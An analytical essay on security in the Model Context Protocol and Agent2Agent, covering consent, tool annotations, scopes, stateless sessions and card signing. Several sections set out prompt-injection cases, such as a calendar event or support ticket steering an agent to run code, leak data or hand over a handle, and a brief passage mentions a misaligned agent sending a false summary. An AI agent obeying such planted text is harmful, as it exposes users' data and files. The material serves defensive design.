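### Lock-in or a boundary of responsibility

Anthropic's reported reasons concern who is responsible for security. If compatibility had been its main concern, one would expect it to say so, and perhaps to accept the "dangerous mode" setting as an easy compromise, but it declined that too. The maintainers were also willing to break older programs in the July 2026 revision. Anthropic chose this design in 2024, when MCP had no installed base to protect, and Jupyter's developers had chosen the same design about a decade earlier.

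The usual mechanism of lock-in is also weak here, because a host can restrict what it starts without any server's cooperation. LiteLLM fixed its flaw without having to wait for other products. In Bucknall and colleagues' terms, the economic obstacle is small, because a host that adds a restriction immediately protects its own users.

The larger obstacle is practical, because every new local server adds another free-form entry that a manifest would have to replace. A strict version therefore becomes harder to introduce each month, whatever Anthropic's reasons for refusing. The refusal is best explained as a principled boundary, but it may become lock-in if the maintainers later change their minds.

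The boundary is much easier to defend for a laptop than for a hosted product. Still, Anthropic could have kept free-form commands for laptops and offered manifest-only launch as an option in the SDKs without breaking anything. If it added the option now, new hosted products could adopt it without having to convert old entries. Lock-in would be a good explanation if those products adopted it while older ones kept free-form commands because their customers' entries depended on them.

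## Tool permissions and user consent left to the application

An assistant with a valid token for a user's email can forward a confidential contract to a stranger and still pass every OAuth check, because the mail server has no way to verify that the user wanted to send the message. Logging in doesn't determine which of the permitted tools an agent may use for a particular task, or whether a person must approve each use. MCP leaves most of these decisions to the host application, which also decides which local programs to start.

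### Consent in the specification

The first revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Specification* (2024) included the sentence "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". This "must" is in lower case, and the specification treats such words as binding only when they appear in capitals. A few lines later, the maintainers wrote that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and that developers SHOULD build consent into their applications. The current text keeps both passages.

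The detailed rules for tools are also recommendations. In November 2024, Model Context Protocol advised that there SHOULD always be a person who can deny a tool call, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses the same wording. Clients SHOULD also show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, so that the user can notice any private data. A host that runs every tool without asking goes against this advice but still complies with the protocol.

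The protocol can't enforce consent because the server has no access to the user's screen. A `tools/call` message contains the tool's name, its inputs and some technical details about the client. If the maintainers added a field for confirming the user's approval, a poorly designed host could fill it in without asking the user. OAuth avoids this problem at login by sending the user to a page that the client doesn't control, but few people would accept this for every tool call.

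The maintainers wrote firmer rules for elicitation, in which a server asks the user a question through the client. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires clients to show which server is asking and let the user decline. It bars servers from using these forms to ask for passwords or payment credentials, and requires them to send the user to a web page for those. The maintainers made these rules mandatory even though a server can't check the client's dialog here either, so they could have done the same for approval of tool calls. That would have put every agent that works unattended in breach of the protocol, which may be why they didn't.

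Bucknall and colleagues point out that this approach places responsibility for safety and privacy on downstream developers and users.

### Labels that a server writes about itself

In March 2025, the maintainers added optional tool annotations, which consist of a display name and four labels that describe how a tool behaves. Model Context Protocol (2026) reviewed them a year later.

| Label | What it indicates | Assumed if missing |
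|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside systems | True |

A host can use these labels to decide when to interrupt the user. For example, it might run a read-only search immediately but show a dialog before deleting files. A host that follows the defaults treats an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive.

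Servers write their own labels, so a malicious one can describe a tool that deletes files as read-only. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, asked during the original review how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore labels from untrusted servers entirely. The maintainers decided to call every label a hint and require clients to distrust it unless it comes from a trusted server, leaving each client to decide which servers to trust.

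Labels are therefore most useful inside a company that runs both the servers and the hosts. Outside such companies, Model Context Protocol found that many servers omitted labels and that clients varied in how strictly they applied the defaults. No MCP client let users filter tools by label. The nearest equivalent in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had turned on.

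### Permissions that a server can enforce

Model Context Protocol added incremental permission in November 2025, which lets a client request a missing scope after the server refuses a call. This is a much stronger safeguard. It works even if the host handles consent poorly or someone has tricked the model, because the server checks the token's scope. An agent whose token covers only reading can't delete anything through that server.

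How much this helps depends on how the operator divides the scopes. Stack Overflow recommends separating reading, writing and deleting, and avoiding broad scopes such as "admin". Under the July 2026 rules, a server may also limit its tool list to those that a token's scopes permit, so the others needn't be sent to the model.

But a scope covers a type of operation, whatever its purpose. Permission to send email covers both a reply to a colleague and a contract sent to a stranger. A user who grants write access so an agent can correct one document may also have granted it for every other document on the server. A client can give up a scope it no longer needs when it renews its token, though Stack Overflow warns that support for this may be spotty.

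The July 2026 revision also restricted when a server may ask the user a question. Earlier versions recommended that such questions relate to a client request, and Model Context Protocol's *SEP-2260* (2026) made this a requirement. The working group behind the proposal wanted to help users understand why a question had appeared and to spare developers from supporting requests that a server could send at any time.

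In an example from Model Context Protocol, a server replies to a tool call by asking "Delete 3 files?". The client puts the question to the user, then repeats the call with the answer attached. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* makes this the only supported method, so a server can question the user only when replying to a client. A malicious server can still ask a misleading question during an ordinary call, and the call itself may have come from an agent following an attacker's instructions.

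Restricting these questions was easy because hardly anyone was relying on what the proposed rule would prohibit. The working group searched GitHub and found only one program that broke the rule, a contrived example belonging to the proposal's author. The new message format did break older programs, however.

| Rule | Added | What happens if someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| A person can deny tool calls | November 2024 | The tool runs anyway |
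| Tools have honest labels | March 2025 | The host may skip a needed warning |
| A call needs the right scope | November 2025 | The server refuses the call |
| Servers ask questions only during a client's request | July 2026 | A current client has no supported way to receive the question |

### How a tool's text becomes an instruction

None of these rules prevents prompt injection. Tool descriptions and results reach the model as text in the same context as the user's request. The model cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from text meant as data, such as a calendar entry.

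Model Context Protocol describes a demonstration in which researchers put malicious text in a Google Calendar event's description. The agent had an MCP calendar server and a tool that could run code on the user's machine. When the model read the event, it could take the text as an instruction and use the code tool to carry it out. A stricter login to the calendar wouldn't have helped, since the user was entitled to read the event and the server returned it correctly.

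The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together make data theft possible: an agent can read private data, encounters untrusted content and can send information out. A user might connect a mail archive, a web browser and a messaging service on different days, and approve each one for good reasons. The agent then meets all three conditions, though nobody approved the combination. Users can't see this risk from a label on a single tool, because the risk depends on what else is connected.

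According to Model Context Protocol (MCP), several open proposals would add labels to help clients recognise such combinations. GitHub and OpenAI staff wrote one of them, on trust and sensitivity, after finding gaps while running MCP in production. It was still a draft in spring 2026, and Model Context Protocol listed how labels relate to human approval as an open question.

### The Postmark server

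A server can also turn malicious after the user has approved it. Bucknall and colleagues cite an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark, which "built trust over 15 versions" before its developer secretly added code that copied users' email to an outsider. Anyone who inspected an earlier version would have found a working email tool and could reasonably have approved it, but that approval still applied after the code changed.

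This is a serious weakness because most clients treat installation as a sign that the user trusts the server. Asking the user to approve every call might not have helped much either. If the server added the extra recipient after receiving the call, a dialog showing the model's inputs would have listed only the intended one. A firewall that let the server contact only Postmark could also have failed, since a blind copy can go out through Postmark like any other message.

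Tying approval to the exact version would have been more useful, because the host could have refused to run the changed program until someone approved it again, much as Hirschberg suggested for configuration files. A user might still have approved the update without reading the code, but a company could have held it back for review. The Postmark attack didn't depend on confusing a model, so solving prompt injection wouldn't have prevented it.

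### How many applications ask for approval

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) examined whether hosts follow the advice on human approval. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi searched GitHub for code and descriptions typical of MCP hosts and discarded very small projects and those with fewer than 10 stars. They then used a language model to pick out the real hosts, which left 1,723 open-source applications.

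The researchers read the code of 50 applications to develop their categories, and a second language model classified the rest. An application counted as requiring approval only if its code clearly stopped a tool from running until the user had responded. When the researchers checked 30 randomly chosen applications by hand, 96.5% of the model's classifications were correct.

Only 638 of the 1,714 applications they could classify on this point (37.2%) had such a step. Far more (77.2%) let users switch servers or tools on and off in advance, and 90.8% kept some kind of log. The applications combined these controls as follows.

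| Controls in the application | Share |
|---|---|
| Log, on/off list and approval | 32.3% |
| Log and on/off list, without approval | 40.0% |
| Log only | 16.4% |
| None of the three | 3.5% |
| Other combinations | About 8% |

Roughly a fifth of the applications therefore ran tools at the model's request without any check. A log might help someone work out later what happened, but it can't prevent an action such as sending an email.

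Some of these applications may not need approval. Only 68.7% were assistants for end users, and the other 31.3% were development tools or infrastructure. But even if none of that 31.3% required approval, the share of assistants without it would be at least

(62.8 − 31.3) / 68.7 = 46%.

The 37.2% figure could also overstate oversight, because it counts applications that let users turn approval off. The desktop assistant 5ire, for instance, lets users allow a tool always, never or just once. The study covers only open-source code and doesn't weight applications by number of users, so it can't show how often people approve tool calls in practice.

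The missing approval steps matter more as tools become more powerful. Majeed and colleagues cite Stein's analysis of 177,436 tools, in which tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026.

Lock-in explains little of this, because a host can add an approval step without changing any server. Developers' preference is a better explanation for at least some applications. Model Context Protocol reports that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead, while companies want more labels. The developers' objection is reasonable, because confirming every call for an agent that makes 60 an hour would interrupt the user about once a minute, and people who see that many dialogs are likely to stop reading them.

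### Servers that don't know who is calling

Approval also means little if a server applies one caller's permission to another. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this "caller identity confusion". Suppose an employee's assistant logs in to a cloud drive through an MCP server, and the server saves the login. Later, a different program calls the same server. If the server doesn't check who is calling, it uses the saved login and gives that program the employee's files, even though nobody has stolen a password or token.

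Huang and colleagues found three authorization patterns. Some servers perform no checks. Many check once and reuse the result for every later call. A smaller number, the only ones that distinguish between callers, tie the authorization to a particular caller and ask again when a new one appears.

To measure the problem, the researchers built a tool that finds where a call starts a real operation in a server's code, traces the paths to sensitive actions, such as running a command, and looks for an authorization check along the way. For servers that save a login, it also runs selected tests to see whether later calls succeed without a new check. Of 6,137 servers, 2,846 (46.4%) had missing, cached or reused authorization. The share was 52% among servers aimed at developers, and the problem was also common among highly starred projects.

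The figure combines problems of very different severity. Reusing a login does little harm if only one program can reach the server, as is usually the case with stdio, but the same code could be dangerous if anyone on a network can reach it. Huang and colleagues separately examined 87 popular MCP-related projects and found that 8, a much smaller share, had serious authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

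Huang and colleagues contrast MCP with Android, where the operating system checks permission whenever an app tries to use the camera or microphone, so the app's developer can't leave the check out. With MCP, each server's developer has to write their own checks. The researchers doubt that a single permission system could cover everything MCP tools do.

The July 2026 revision makes it easier to check each call separately. The Agentic AI Foundation wrote that the previous version had no clean way to authorize one call from one agent on behalf of one user, because part of the necessary information was tied to the connection. Each request now carries that information. The current documentation also advises servers that use authentication to check the caller's authorization on every call, even when the caller supplies a valid reference to, for example, a shopping basket. This is only guidance,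 and it has no effect on existing servers until their developers change the code.

### An early design choice or an unsolved problem

One possible explanation for these weaknesses comes from the entrenchment objection. In 2024, MCP's designers let servers describe themselves in free text and left approval to the host. Tens of thousands of servers now work that way. If the maintainers made labels compulsory, for example, every server without them would need an update. They kept labels optional to make servers easy to write, and one result is patchy coverage.

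The other explanation, which is much stronger for prompt injection, is that nobody knows how to make a model reliably separate data from instructions. Model Context Protocol points out that a single injected instruction can make an agent with unrestricted command-line access leak data, whether its tools came through MCP or were built into the host. MCP makes it easier to assemble a dangerous combination of tools, but agents without MCP have the same weakness. A protocol designed today could put trusted instructions and untrusted data in separate fields, but this would help only if models treated the two differently every time.

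Old servers also have little to do with the slow progress on better labels. The maintainers want each proposed label to lead to a definite change in what a client does, and they ask whether the label would be useful coming from a server the client doesn't trust. Spahr-Summers raised the trust question when the labels were first proposed, well before MCP had a large installed base.

Neglect, convenience and weak defaults probably account for most of the other weaknesses. Neither earlier explanation fits them very well, since known methods could have reduced the harm from the Postmark server, and developers can add approval steps and caller checks one program at a time.

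Lock-in isn't the main obstacle now, but it could become important if someone finds a reliable defence against prompt injection. If the defence worked within the model alone, developers could deploy it by updating their models. But if it required every server to mark which text came from a trusted source, the old servers would have to be updated too, which would make the early design hard to undo.

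### What stricter permissions could limit

A host can limit the damage from prompt injection even if it can't stop the model from following injected instructions. Model Context Protocol quotes a proposal from a reader of Willison's newsletter to treat a session as "tainted" once the agent has read untrusted content. The host would then block any action that could send data out, or ask the user first.

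Suppose a user asks an agent to read a supplier's web page, compare it with an internal price list and email a summary to a colleague. The host marks the session as tainted when the agent opens the page. If hidden text on the page causes the model to try to send the price list to an attacker, the host holds the email and shows the user its recipient and contents. The user can refuse to send it, even though the model has already followed the hidden instruction.

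The host would also interrupt the legitimate email to the colleague, which would take the user some time. It could skip the question for addresses the user had already approved. The host would also need to identify which tools can send data out, and it can't rely on an untrusted server's labels to do this. The safest approach is to assume that any tool from such a server can send data out, which is consistent with MCP's existing defaults.

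Narrow scopes would also restrict what an agent can do through each server, and tying a login to one caller would stop other programs from using it. Network controls and sandboxes can restrict a local server that doesn't behave as described. None of these measures requires everyone to change at once. Hosts can introduce the tainted-session rule and version-specific approval on their own, while scopes and caller checks need changes to each server.

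These limits apply whatever the agent's reason for acting, so they would also restrain a misaligned agent that nobody had attacked. They do much less to prevent harm from permitted actions. An agent that is allowed to email a colleague can still send a false summary, and a user who sees only the finished text may have no reason to reject it.

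## Breaking changes that went through: transports, batching and sessions in MCP

MCP's maintainers have broken compatibility several times to improve how the protocol runs. They replaced its first remote transport four months after launch and withdrew a message format twelve weeks after adding it. In July 2026 they removed the handshake that had opened every connection. This last change is the strongest evidence against lock-in, because it came after SDK downloads had passed 400 million a month.

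### Two early reversals

In MCP's original remote mode, HTTP+SSE, a client kept one connection open to receive messages and sent its own messages to a separate address. The March 2025 revision introduced Streamable HTTP, which uses a single address for both. MCP was four months old and most servers were local, so few operators had remote servers to convert.

The maintainers described HTTP+SSE as deprecated but set no removal date, and Model Context Protocol notes that developers were still asking for one in 2026. The July 2026 revision put HTTP+SSE on a formal list of deprecated features. The proposal behind that list gave it a three-month grace period, while the release announcement promised a year. HTTP+SSE is still in the specification twenty months after its replacement came out.

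Batching, which let a program send several requests in one message, lasted a much shorter time. The maintainers added it in March 2025, and Model Context Protocol lists its removal in the June revision, with no deprecation period. Nobody had much time to depend on it, which is roughly what defenders of early release would hope for.

### One tool call before and after

In an example from Model Context Protocol, an assistant called `my-app` uses a server's `search` tool to look up otters. Under the November 2025 rules, the client first sent an `initialize` message with its name, its protocol version and the optional features it supported. The server replied with its own details and a session identifier, such as `1868a90c-3a3f-4f5b`. The client then included that identifier in its search request.

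This works well when the server is one program on one machine. A busy service runs many copies of the program, and a load balancer sends each request to one of them. If copy A issued the identifier and the search request reaches copy B, B has no record of the session. Operators had to always route each client to the same copy, or give all the copies a shared database of sessions. With the first method, clients lost their sessions if their copy crashed.

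In the July 2026 version, the client just sends the search request. The request contains the protocol version and the client's details, so any copy of the server can answer it. The client can first send a new `server/discover` message to find out what the server supports, but it doesn't have to. The tool's name also appears in the request's headers, where a load balancer or firewall can read it without parsing the message.

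Servers that still need to keep data between calls can give the model a reference, called a handle. For example, a shop's `create_basket` tool might return `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model includes whenever it adds an item or checks out. The server stores the basket as before, but the model now keeps track of which basket it is using.

### Why the maintainers made a clean break

In December 2025, Model Context Protocol's *Exploring the Future of MCP Transports* described the old kind of connection as a bottleneck for large deployments. Much of the traffic was also overhead. In September 2025, the server run by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, received only about 3 tool or prompt calls for every 100 handshakes, according to figures from the developer evalstate.

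*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal to remove sessions, describes a deeper problem with them, which is that the specification never defined how long a session should last. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, most desktop applications kept one until the user closed them, and web clients typically started one for each page load. A server that tied a shopping basket to the session could lose the basket before the next call, or share it among unrelated conversations.

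A session also gave every piece of stored information the same scope. In Alexander's example, an agent sends several subagents to research products. They should fill one shared basket, but each needs its own browser. If they share a session, they interfere with each other's browsing, and separate sessions give them separate baskets. With handles, the main agent can pass the same basket to all of them while each opens its own browser.

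In *Make MCP Stateless*, Hefner and Roth (2025) considered keeping the handshake as an option but rejected the idea because every client and server would have had to build and test two ways of working. Optional sessions would also have kept clients from safely reusing tool lists, since any server might show different tools in different sessions. A client had to fetch the list again for each session. With 20 subagents and 5 servers, that meant 100 requests, compared with 5 if the subagents could share the lists.

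Alexander therefore proposed removing sessions with no deprecation period. Servers that relied on sessions could stay on the old protocol version until their developers rewrote them. For an estimate of how many servers would be affected, the proposal cites a survey in which a language model classified a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers.

| Use of the session identifier | Share of servers |
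|---|---|
| None | 90.0% |
| Standard setup code only | 6.3% |
| Storing information such as a basket | 2.5% |
| Routing requests in a proxy or gateway | 0.7% |
| Login data | 0.5% |

Only 3.7% of the servers used the identifier for their own purposes. The share of users affected could be higher, because the survey left out closed-source services and gave a hobby project the same weight as a large platform. The survey also didn't cover the handshake, which was mandatory. Every client and server needed new code to work without it, though the SDKs supply most of that code.

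### Deprecated features and the test period

The maintainers left other unwanted features working, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists them as features that developers should stop adopting.

| Deprecated feature | Purpose | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Roots | Tells a server which folders to work with | Give the paths as tool inputs or in the server's settings |
| Sampling | Lets a server use the client's language model | Call a model provider directly |
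| Logging | Sends a server's log messages to the client | Use standard logging tools |
| HTTP+SSE | First remote transport | Streamable HTTP |
| Dynamic Client Registration | Registers unknown clients | Client ID Metadata Documents |

Sampling had been in MCP since its launch, but Archestra's *State of MCP, mid-2026 snapshot* (2026) reports that most deployed servers didn't use it. Jaiswal's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) adds that sampling made the security of servers harder to reason about, because they could call back into the client's model.

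The maintainers fixed the text of the release candidate on 21 May 2026 and published the final version on 28 July. They gave SDK and client developers the ten weeks in between to test the changes on real workloads. The four official SDKs in the project's top support tier had to be ready by the end of that period. Their beta versions came out on 29 June, so most server developers had only about four weeks to test with official code. A new rule required every change of this kind to have a matching test in a public conformance suite before it became final.

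Some companies used the new version before it was official. GitHub (2026) announced support on 23 July. The software company Sentry also moved its live server early, and its co-founder David Cramer said that "it didn't break prod" (Carey, 2026, *The next generation of MCP*).

### How far the migration has gone

Publishing the new version didn't disable existing clients and servers, and the Model Context Protocol project had told developers beforehand that these would keep working. A client built for both versions tries the new method first and falls back to the handshake if the server doesn't support it. A server can also answer both kinds of client from one address. The connection fails only when one side supports just the old version and the other just the new one.

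Upgrading an SDK doesn't always change which protocol versions a server supports. With the Python and C# SDKs, a remote server gains the new protocol version when its developer upgrades. With TypeScript and Go, the developer also has to turn it on. That default is cautious, but it means some servers will run the latest SDK and still support only the old protocol. Gateways, which pass messages between many clients and servers, can also keep the old protocol in use. According to *MCP 2026-07-28 Support in AISIX AI Gateway*, the AISIX gateway contacts servers with the old handshake unless the operator changes a setting.

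Large operators adopted the new version quickly. Cloudflare supported it on its hosting platform from the first day, and Amazon offered it in its service for running agents. On the client side, Anthropic was still rolling out support across its Claude products on release day.

The Agentic AI Foundation concluded from such announcements, in *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*, that "the ecosystem adopted it almost immediately". But in the November scan by Wang and colleagues, 72.9% of the registry servers they could observe still supported only the old connection method.

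Both accounts can be right, because a few large companies may handle a big share of the traffic while thousands of small servers stay unchanged, much as happened with HTTPS. But even when a server supports the new version, its clients may not use it, and a client that hasn't been updated will still start with the handshake.

The specification and the main SDKs have changed, but deployed systems have only partly switched. Wang and colleagues' scans suggest that operators have barely begun to retire the old method.

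That delay means supporting several versions at once, which Arcade warns takes real work and is hard to sustain. Arcade has an interest in saying so, because it sells a gateway that translates between the versions, but some large companies that build on MCP made the same complaint to the maintainers, calling indefinite support for old versions "corrosive tech debt". An operator can't end the delay alone. Apify, which hosts an MCP server for the public, points out that it doesn't control the clients that connect.

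### Why operators wanted this change

The companies that had to do the work also benefited. GitHub stopped writing to a session database at every handshake and reading from it on every call. Manufact, which hosts thousands of MCP servers, said the new SDK made its software package about 83% smaller and 25% faster. Google and Hugging Face, which both run large-scale MCP services, had also pushed for the change and helped found the working group that designed it.

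Operators didn't have to wait for old clients to disappear, either. Under the November 2025 rules, the handshake was compulsory but a session identifier was optional, so a server could already answer many old clients without storing sessions. Such a server couldn't ask the user a question partway through a tool call, because that needed an open connection. Supabase, a database company, ran its server this way, so it couldn't ask users to confirm a query that would delete data. The July version lets it ask without an open connection.

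In the earlier adoption example, supporting a second version cost the operator 5 and was worthwhile once more than 5 of its 100 clients had moved. If the new version also immediately saves the operator 10 in running costs, supporting it is worthwhile before any client has moved. Dropping the old version is no easier, since the operator would still lose every client that depends on it.

The removal of sessions met both of Thaler's conditions for an easy transition, because operators benefited from their own work and could act alone. Security improvements seldom meet both conditions and often meet neither. An operator who adds a login to an open server does the work, while much of the benefit goes to the people whose data the server holds. And if the operator keeps an insecure method for old clients, attackers can use it too.

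Security improvements can reach developers by shipping with other changes they want. The SDK versions that introduced stateless requests also included the new checks on authorization servers, so a developer who upgraded a client for better performance received the code for both. This helps with protections that an SDK can apply by itself. Upgrading won't make an open server require a login, because its operator still has to decide who may connect.

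The July revision is therefore strong evidence that the maintainers can still change MCP's foundations. It is weaker evidence that they could retire an insecure convention that many people rely on, because few servers used sessions for anything important, operators wanted them removed, and the old method is still available to anyone who needs it.

### The twelve-month rule

The same release introduced a rule that will make another clean break harder. MCP's *Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* requires maintainers to mark a feature as deprecated in a published revision at least twelve months before releasing a revision that removes it. In its account of the policy, Zuplo treats sessions and the handshake as a separate case, because the July revision deleted them without deprecating them first.

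The rule gives developers time to plan. The maintainers had been discussing a release every six months, so twelve months would cover one release for SDK developers to prepare the change and another for everyone else to adopt it. They were reluctant to promise longer because the field moves quickly. Top-tier SDKs must mark deprecated features in their code and should also warn developers whose programs use them. A developer who doesn't use an official SDK, or doesn't read the list of changes, may still not find out until the feature has been removed.

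Batching shows how much the rule can delay a removal. If the rule had applied in June 2025, the maintainers could only have deprecated batching in that month's revision. They would have had to wait until July 2026, the first revision at least a year later, to remove it. Batching would have stayed in the specification for sixteen months instead of three. The maintainers acknowledged this problem and left open whether new features should have an experimental stage with a shorter wait.

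Security problems have a faster route, which takes at least ninety days. It requires a published security advisory or documented attacks, and there must be no way to reduce the risk while keeping the feature. Many weak designs wouldn't qualify. Dynamic Client Registration, for example, wouldn't, because developers can limit the damage by restricting who may register. A convention that is harmless with today's agents but dangerous with more capable ones wouldn't qualify until someone had published an advisory or an attack had taken place.

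Under the rule, the maintainers can still add a safer method in any revision and recommend it immediately, as they did with Client ID Metadata Documents. The bigger problem is probably that the rule gives operators a respectable reason to put off migrating for a year.

### Security work that moved to developers

Critics of the July revision agree that it simplified the protocol but say it left developers with more to get right. *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (SC Media, 2026) summarises an analysis that the security company Akamai published a month before the release. Akamai said the revision removed several old risks, including unprompted questions from servers, but introduced new ones.

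One attack uses the headers that now carry the tool's name. Suppose a company's firewall allows `search` and blocks `delete_file`. An attacker could send a request whose header names `search` while the message inside calls `delete_file`. If the firewall reads only the header, it would let the request through. The specification requires the server to reject a request when the header and message name different tools, so the attack works only if the server lacks that check.

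Akamai also warned that attackers could start long-running, resource-intensive tasks and leave the server to finish them. It raised another concern about MCP Apps, an optional extension that lets a server display interactive pages inside the AI application. An attacker might store a malicious script that runs when another user opens a page. The host has to isolate these pages from the rest of the application, which limits the harm, but a convincing page could still trick someone into giving away private information.

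The sharpest dispute is over handles. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the revision moved enforcement from the protocol to developers. A session identifier travelled in a header that the model never saw, but a handle is part of the conversation, so a prompt injection in, say, a support ticket could get the agent to reveal it. If the server treats anyone who has the handle as its owner, the attacker can then use whatever the handle refers to.

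Alexander had answered much of this in the proposal, several months before Kale's article. Handles will appear in chat logs and in messages between agents, but session identifiers were already risky. The Python SDK, for instance, accepted a session identifier without checking that the person using it had started the session. Alexander recommends that servers check the caller's identity on every call and treat a handle like the address of a Google document, which many people may see but only authorised people can open. Hefner and Roth's proposal likewise requires implementations to authenticate each request, so that removing the handshake doesn't let anyone skip the login.

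A stolen handle poses little risk to a server that follows this advice. For servers without authentication, which have no identity to check, Alexander recommends long random handles that expire. Anyone who obtains such a handle before it expires can still use it, so Kale's objection holds for these servers. It also holds where developers skip the checks. Given how many servers Huang and colleagues found with weak authorization, it seems optimistic to expect most developers to check every handle correctly.

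The protocol can't do this for them because it doesn't define handles. MCP treats `bsk_a1b2c3` as ordinary text, and Alexander's advice about it isn't binding. The proposal leaves room to add a label later so that software can recognise handles. A host could then, for example, stop an agent from sending a handle to a server that hadn't issued it. But this would work only for servers that used the label, and developers have been writing servers without it since July.

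## The Agent2Agent protocol from first draft to version 1.0

Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025, two weeks after MCP gained its first OAuth framework. Unlike MCP, which started without authentication, A2A supported the web's standard login methods from the beginning. Its maintainers made one large incompatible change when they released version 1.0 eleven months later.

### How one agent delegates a task to another

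An agent that accepts work over A2A publishes an agent card, a file that describes its skills, its address and how callers must log in. The card is usually at a fixed path on the agent's website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. A client (the agent looking for help) can also get the card from a catalogue or be given the card's address in advance.

Version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes a sample card for a route-planning agent run by a fictional company, Example Geo Services. Suppose a user asks a travel assistant for a toll-free route from Mountain View to San Francisco's airport, and the assistant fetches this card. The card lists two skills, one for driving routes and one for custom maps. It also gives the address for sending requests and requires callers to log in through Google. Ghumare (2026) points out in *A2A v1.0* that A2A has no standard vocabulary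 for skills, so the assistant typically uses its model to judge from the descriptions whether the planner is suitable.

The assistant then sends the request in ordinary language, with its login credentials attached. The planner checks the credentials, creates a task with its own ID and reports the state `TASK_STATE_WORKING`. If it needs the departure time, it changes the state to `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` and requests it. The assistant sends the time with the same task ID. When the planner has finished, it marks the task completed and returns the route as an "artifact", A2A's name for the output of a task.

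With A2A, the assistant hands over the whole job instead of choosing a particular tool and filling in its inputs, as it would with MCP. It doesn't see which tools the planner uses, what the planner remembers or whether the planner passes part of the work to another agent. The designers wanted this so that companies could cooperate without revealing how their agents work, but it requires the client to trust the other agent a good deal. In an example from Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026), a procurement agent sends large purchase requests to another team's compliance agent for review. The procurement agent receives a verdict, but A2A gives it no way to confirm that the compliance agent applied the right rules.

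### Authentication at launch

Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, promised "parity to OpenAPI's authentication schemes at launch". OpenAPI is a common format for describing web services. The following month, version 0.2.1 of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* supported OpenAPI's four main kinds of login: fixed keys, standard HTTP methods, OAuth, and OpenID Connect (a login standard built on OAuth). It required agents in production to use HTTPS and servers to check every request against the login requirements in their cards.

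The premise that authentication came late is therefore much less true of A2A than of MCP, probably largely because the two protocols were intended for different users. Most early MCP servers ran on the user's own machine, where a login seemed unnecessary, whereas Google designed A2A for companies whose agents would call each other over a network.

Under A2A's early rules, an agent's card could omit any login requirement, although Google advised against this in production. An agent that required no login could therefore comply with the protocol, just as an MCP server without one can. The scans of MCP servers show that operators often don't use the protection a specification offers, so A2A's support for logins at launch doesn't establish that deployed agents require them.

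A2A also left the two parties to decide, outside the protocol, how a client gets its credentials. MCP's maintainers spent much of 2025 on this problem, first with Dynamic Client Registration and then with Client ID Metadata Documents. A2A's approach works well for two companies that already have a contract and can exchange keys, but an assistant that finds an unfamiliar agent in a catalogue may have no way to log in.

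Auth0, a login company that worked with Google on A2A, raised the open questions of how an agent without a user interface should authenticate users and how to give agents only the permissions they need. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) listed agent identity and delegated authority among the subjects that still needed complementary standards. A2A started with mature ways to log in a program, but it provided much less for defining what an agent may do on someone else's behalf.

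### Pausing a task for authorization

An agent may need more access partway through a task. For example, the route planner might need the user's calendar to work out when to arrive. It can change the task's state to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and explain what it needs. The assistant then asks the user, who logs in to the calendar service and approves access.

Ghumare lists this state among the changes in version 1.0, but version 0.2.1 already had it under the name `auth-required`. According to the project's own list of changes, *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*, version 1.0 only renamed it. An early security guide, Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, used the general state for missing input instead.

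Version 1.0 did change how the agent receives the credential. Under version 0.2.1, the client obtained it and sent it to the agent in a later message. Version 1.0 requires the agent to receive it through a separate channel unless the parties have agreed otherwise. This matters when several agents work in a chain. If the assistant had reached the planner through a travel agency's agent, the agency's agent could have read any calendar token in the messages. For parties that still send credentials in messages, the specification recommends encrypting sensitive ones and making each credential usable only by the agent that asked for it.

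The agent can also use the pause to get a person's approval before it deletes or changes something. If the client is working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the question up the chain until someone can answer. But the agent doing the work decides when to pause. If it already has access to a user's files and a prompt injection leads it to delete them, nothing in A2A makes it ask first.

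### What a signature on a card proves

Clients use the card to find where to send a task, so an attacker who can change a card can redirect the task. Version 0.3, released on 30 July 2025, let agents add digital signatures to their cards. The official Python SDK could not create or check these signatures until 12 December, when the project accepted code from the developer sokoliva (2025).

Signing a card takes some care, because two files can mean the same thing but contain different text. One program might list an agent's support for streaming before its support for notifications, while another does the reverse. A signature covers the exact text, so a card that has been rearranged will fail the check even though nobody has tampered with it. Version 1.0 therefore sets out each step:

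1. Remove the signatures themselves and certain fields that contain only default values.
2. Put the remaining fields in a fixed order and remove unnecessary spaces.
3. Sign the resulting text with the agent provider's private key.

The client repeats the first two steps on the card it receives and checks the result with the provider's public key. The rules have to be exact because a genuine card will fail the check if the client's software keeps an empty field that the provider's software removed.

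A valid signature proves that whoever holds the private key signed this exact content. This helps against what Palo Alto Networks calls shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address. The altered card would no longer match Example Geo Services' signature.

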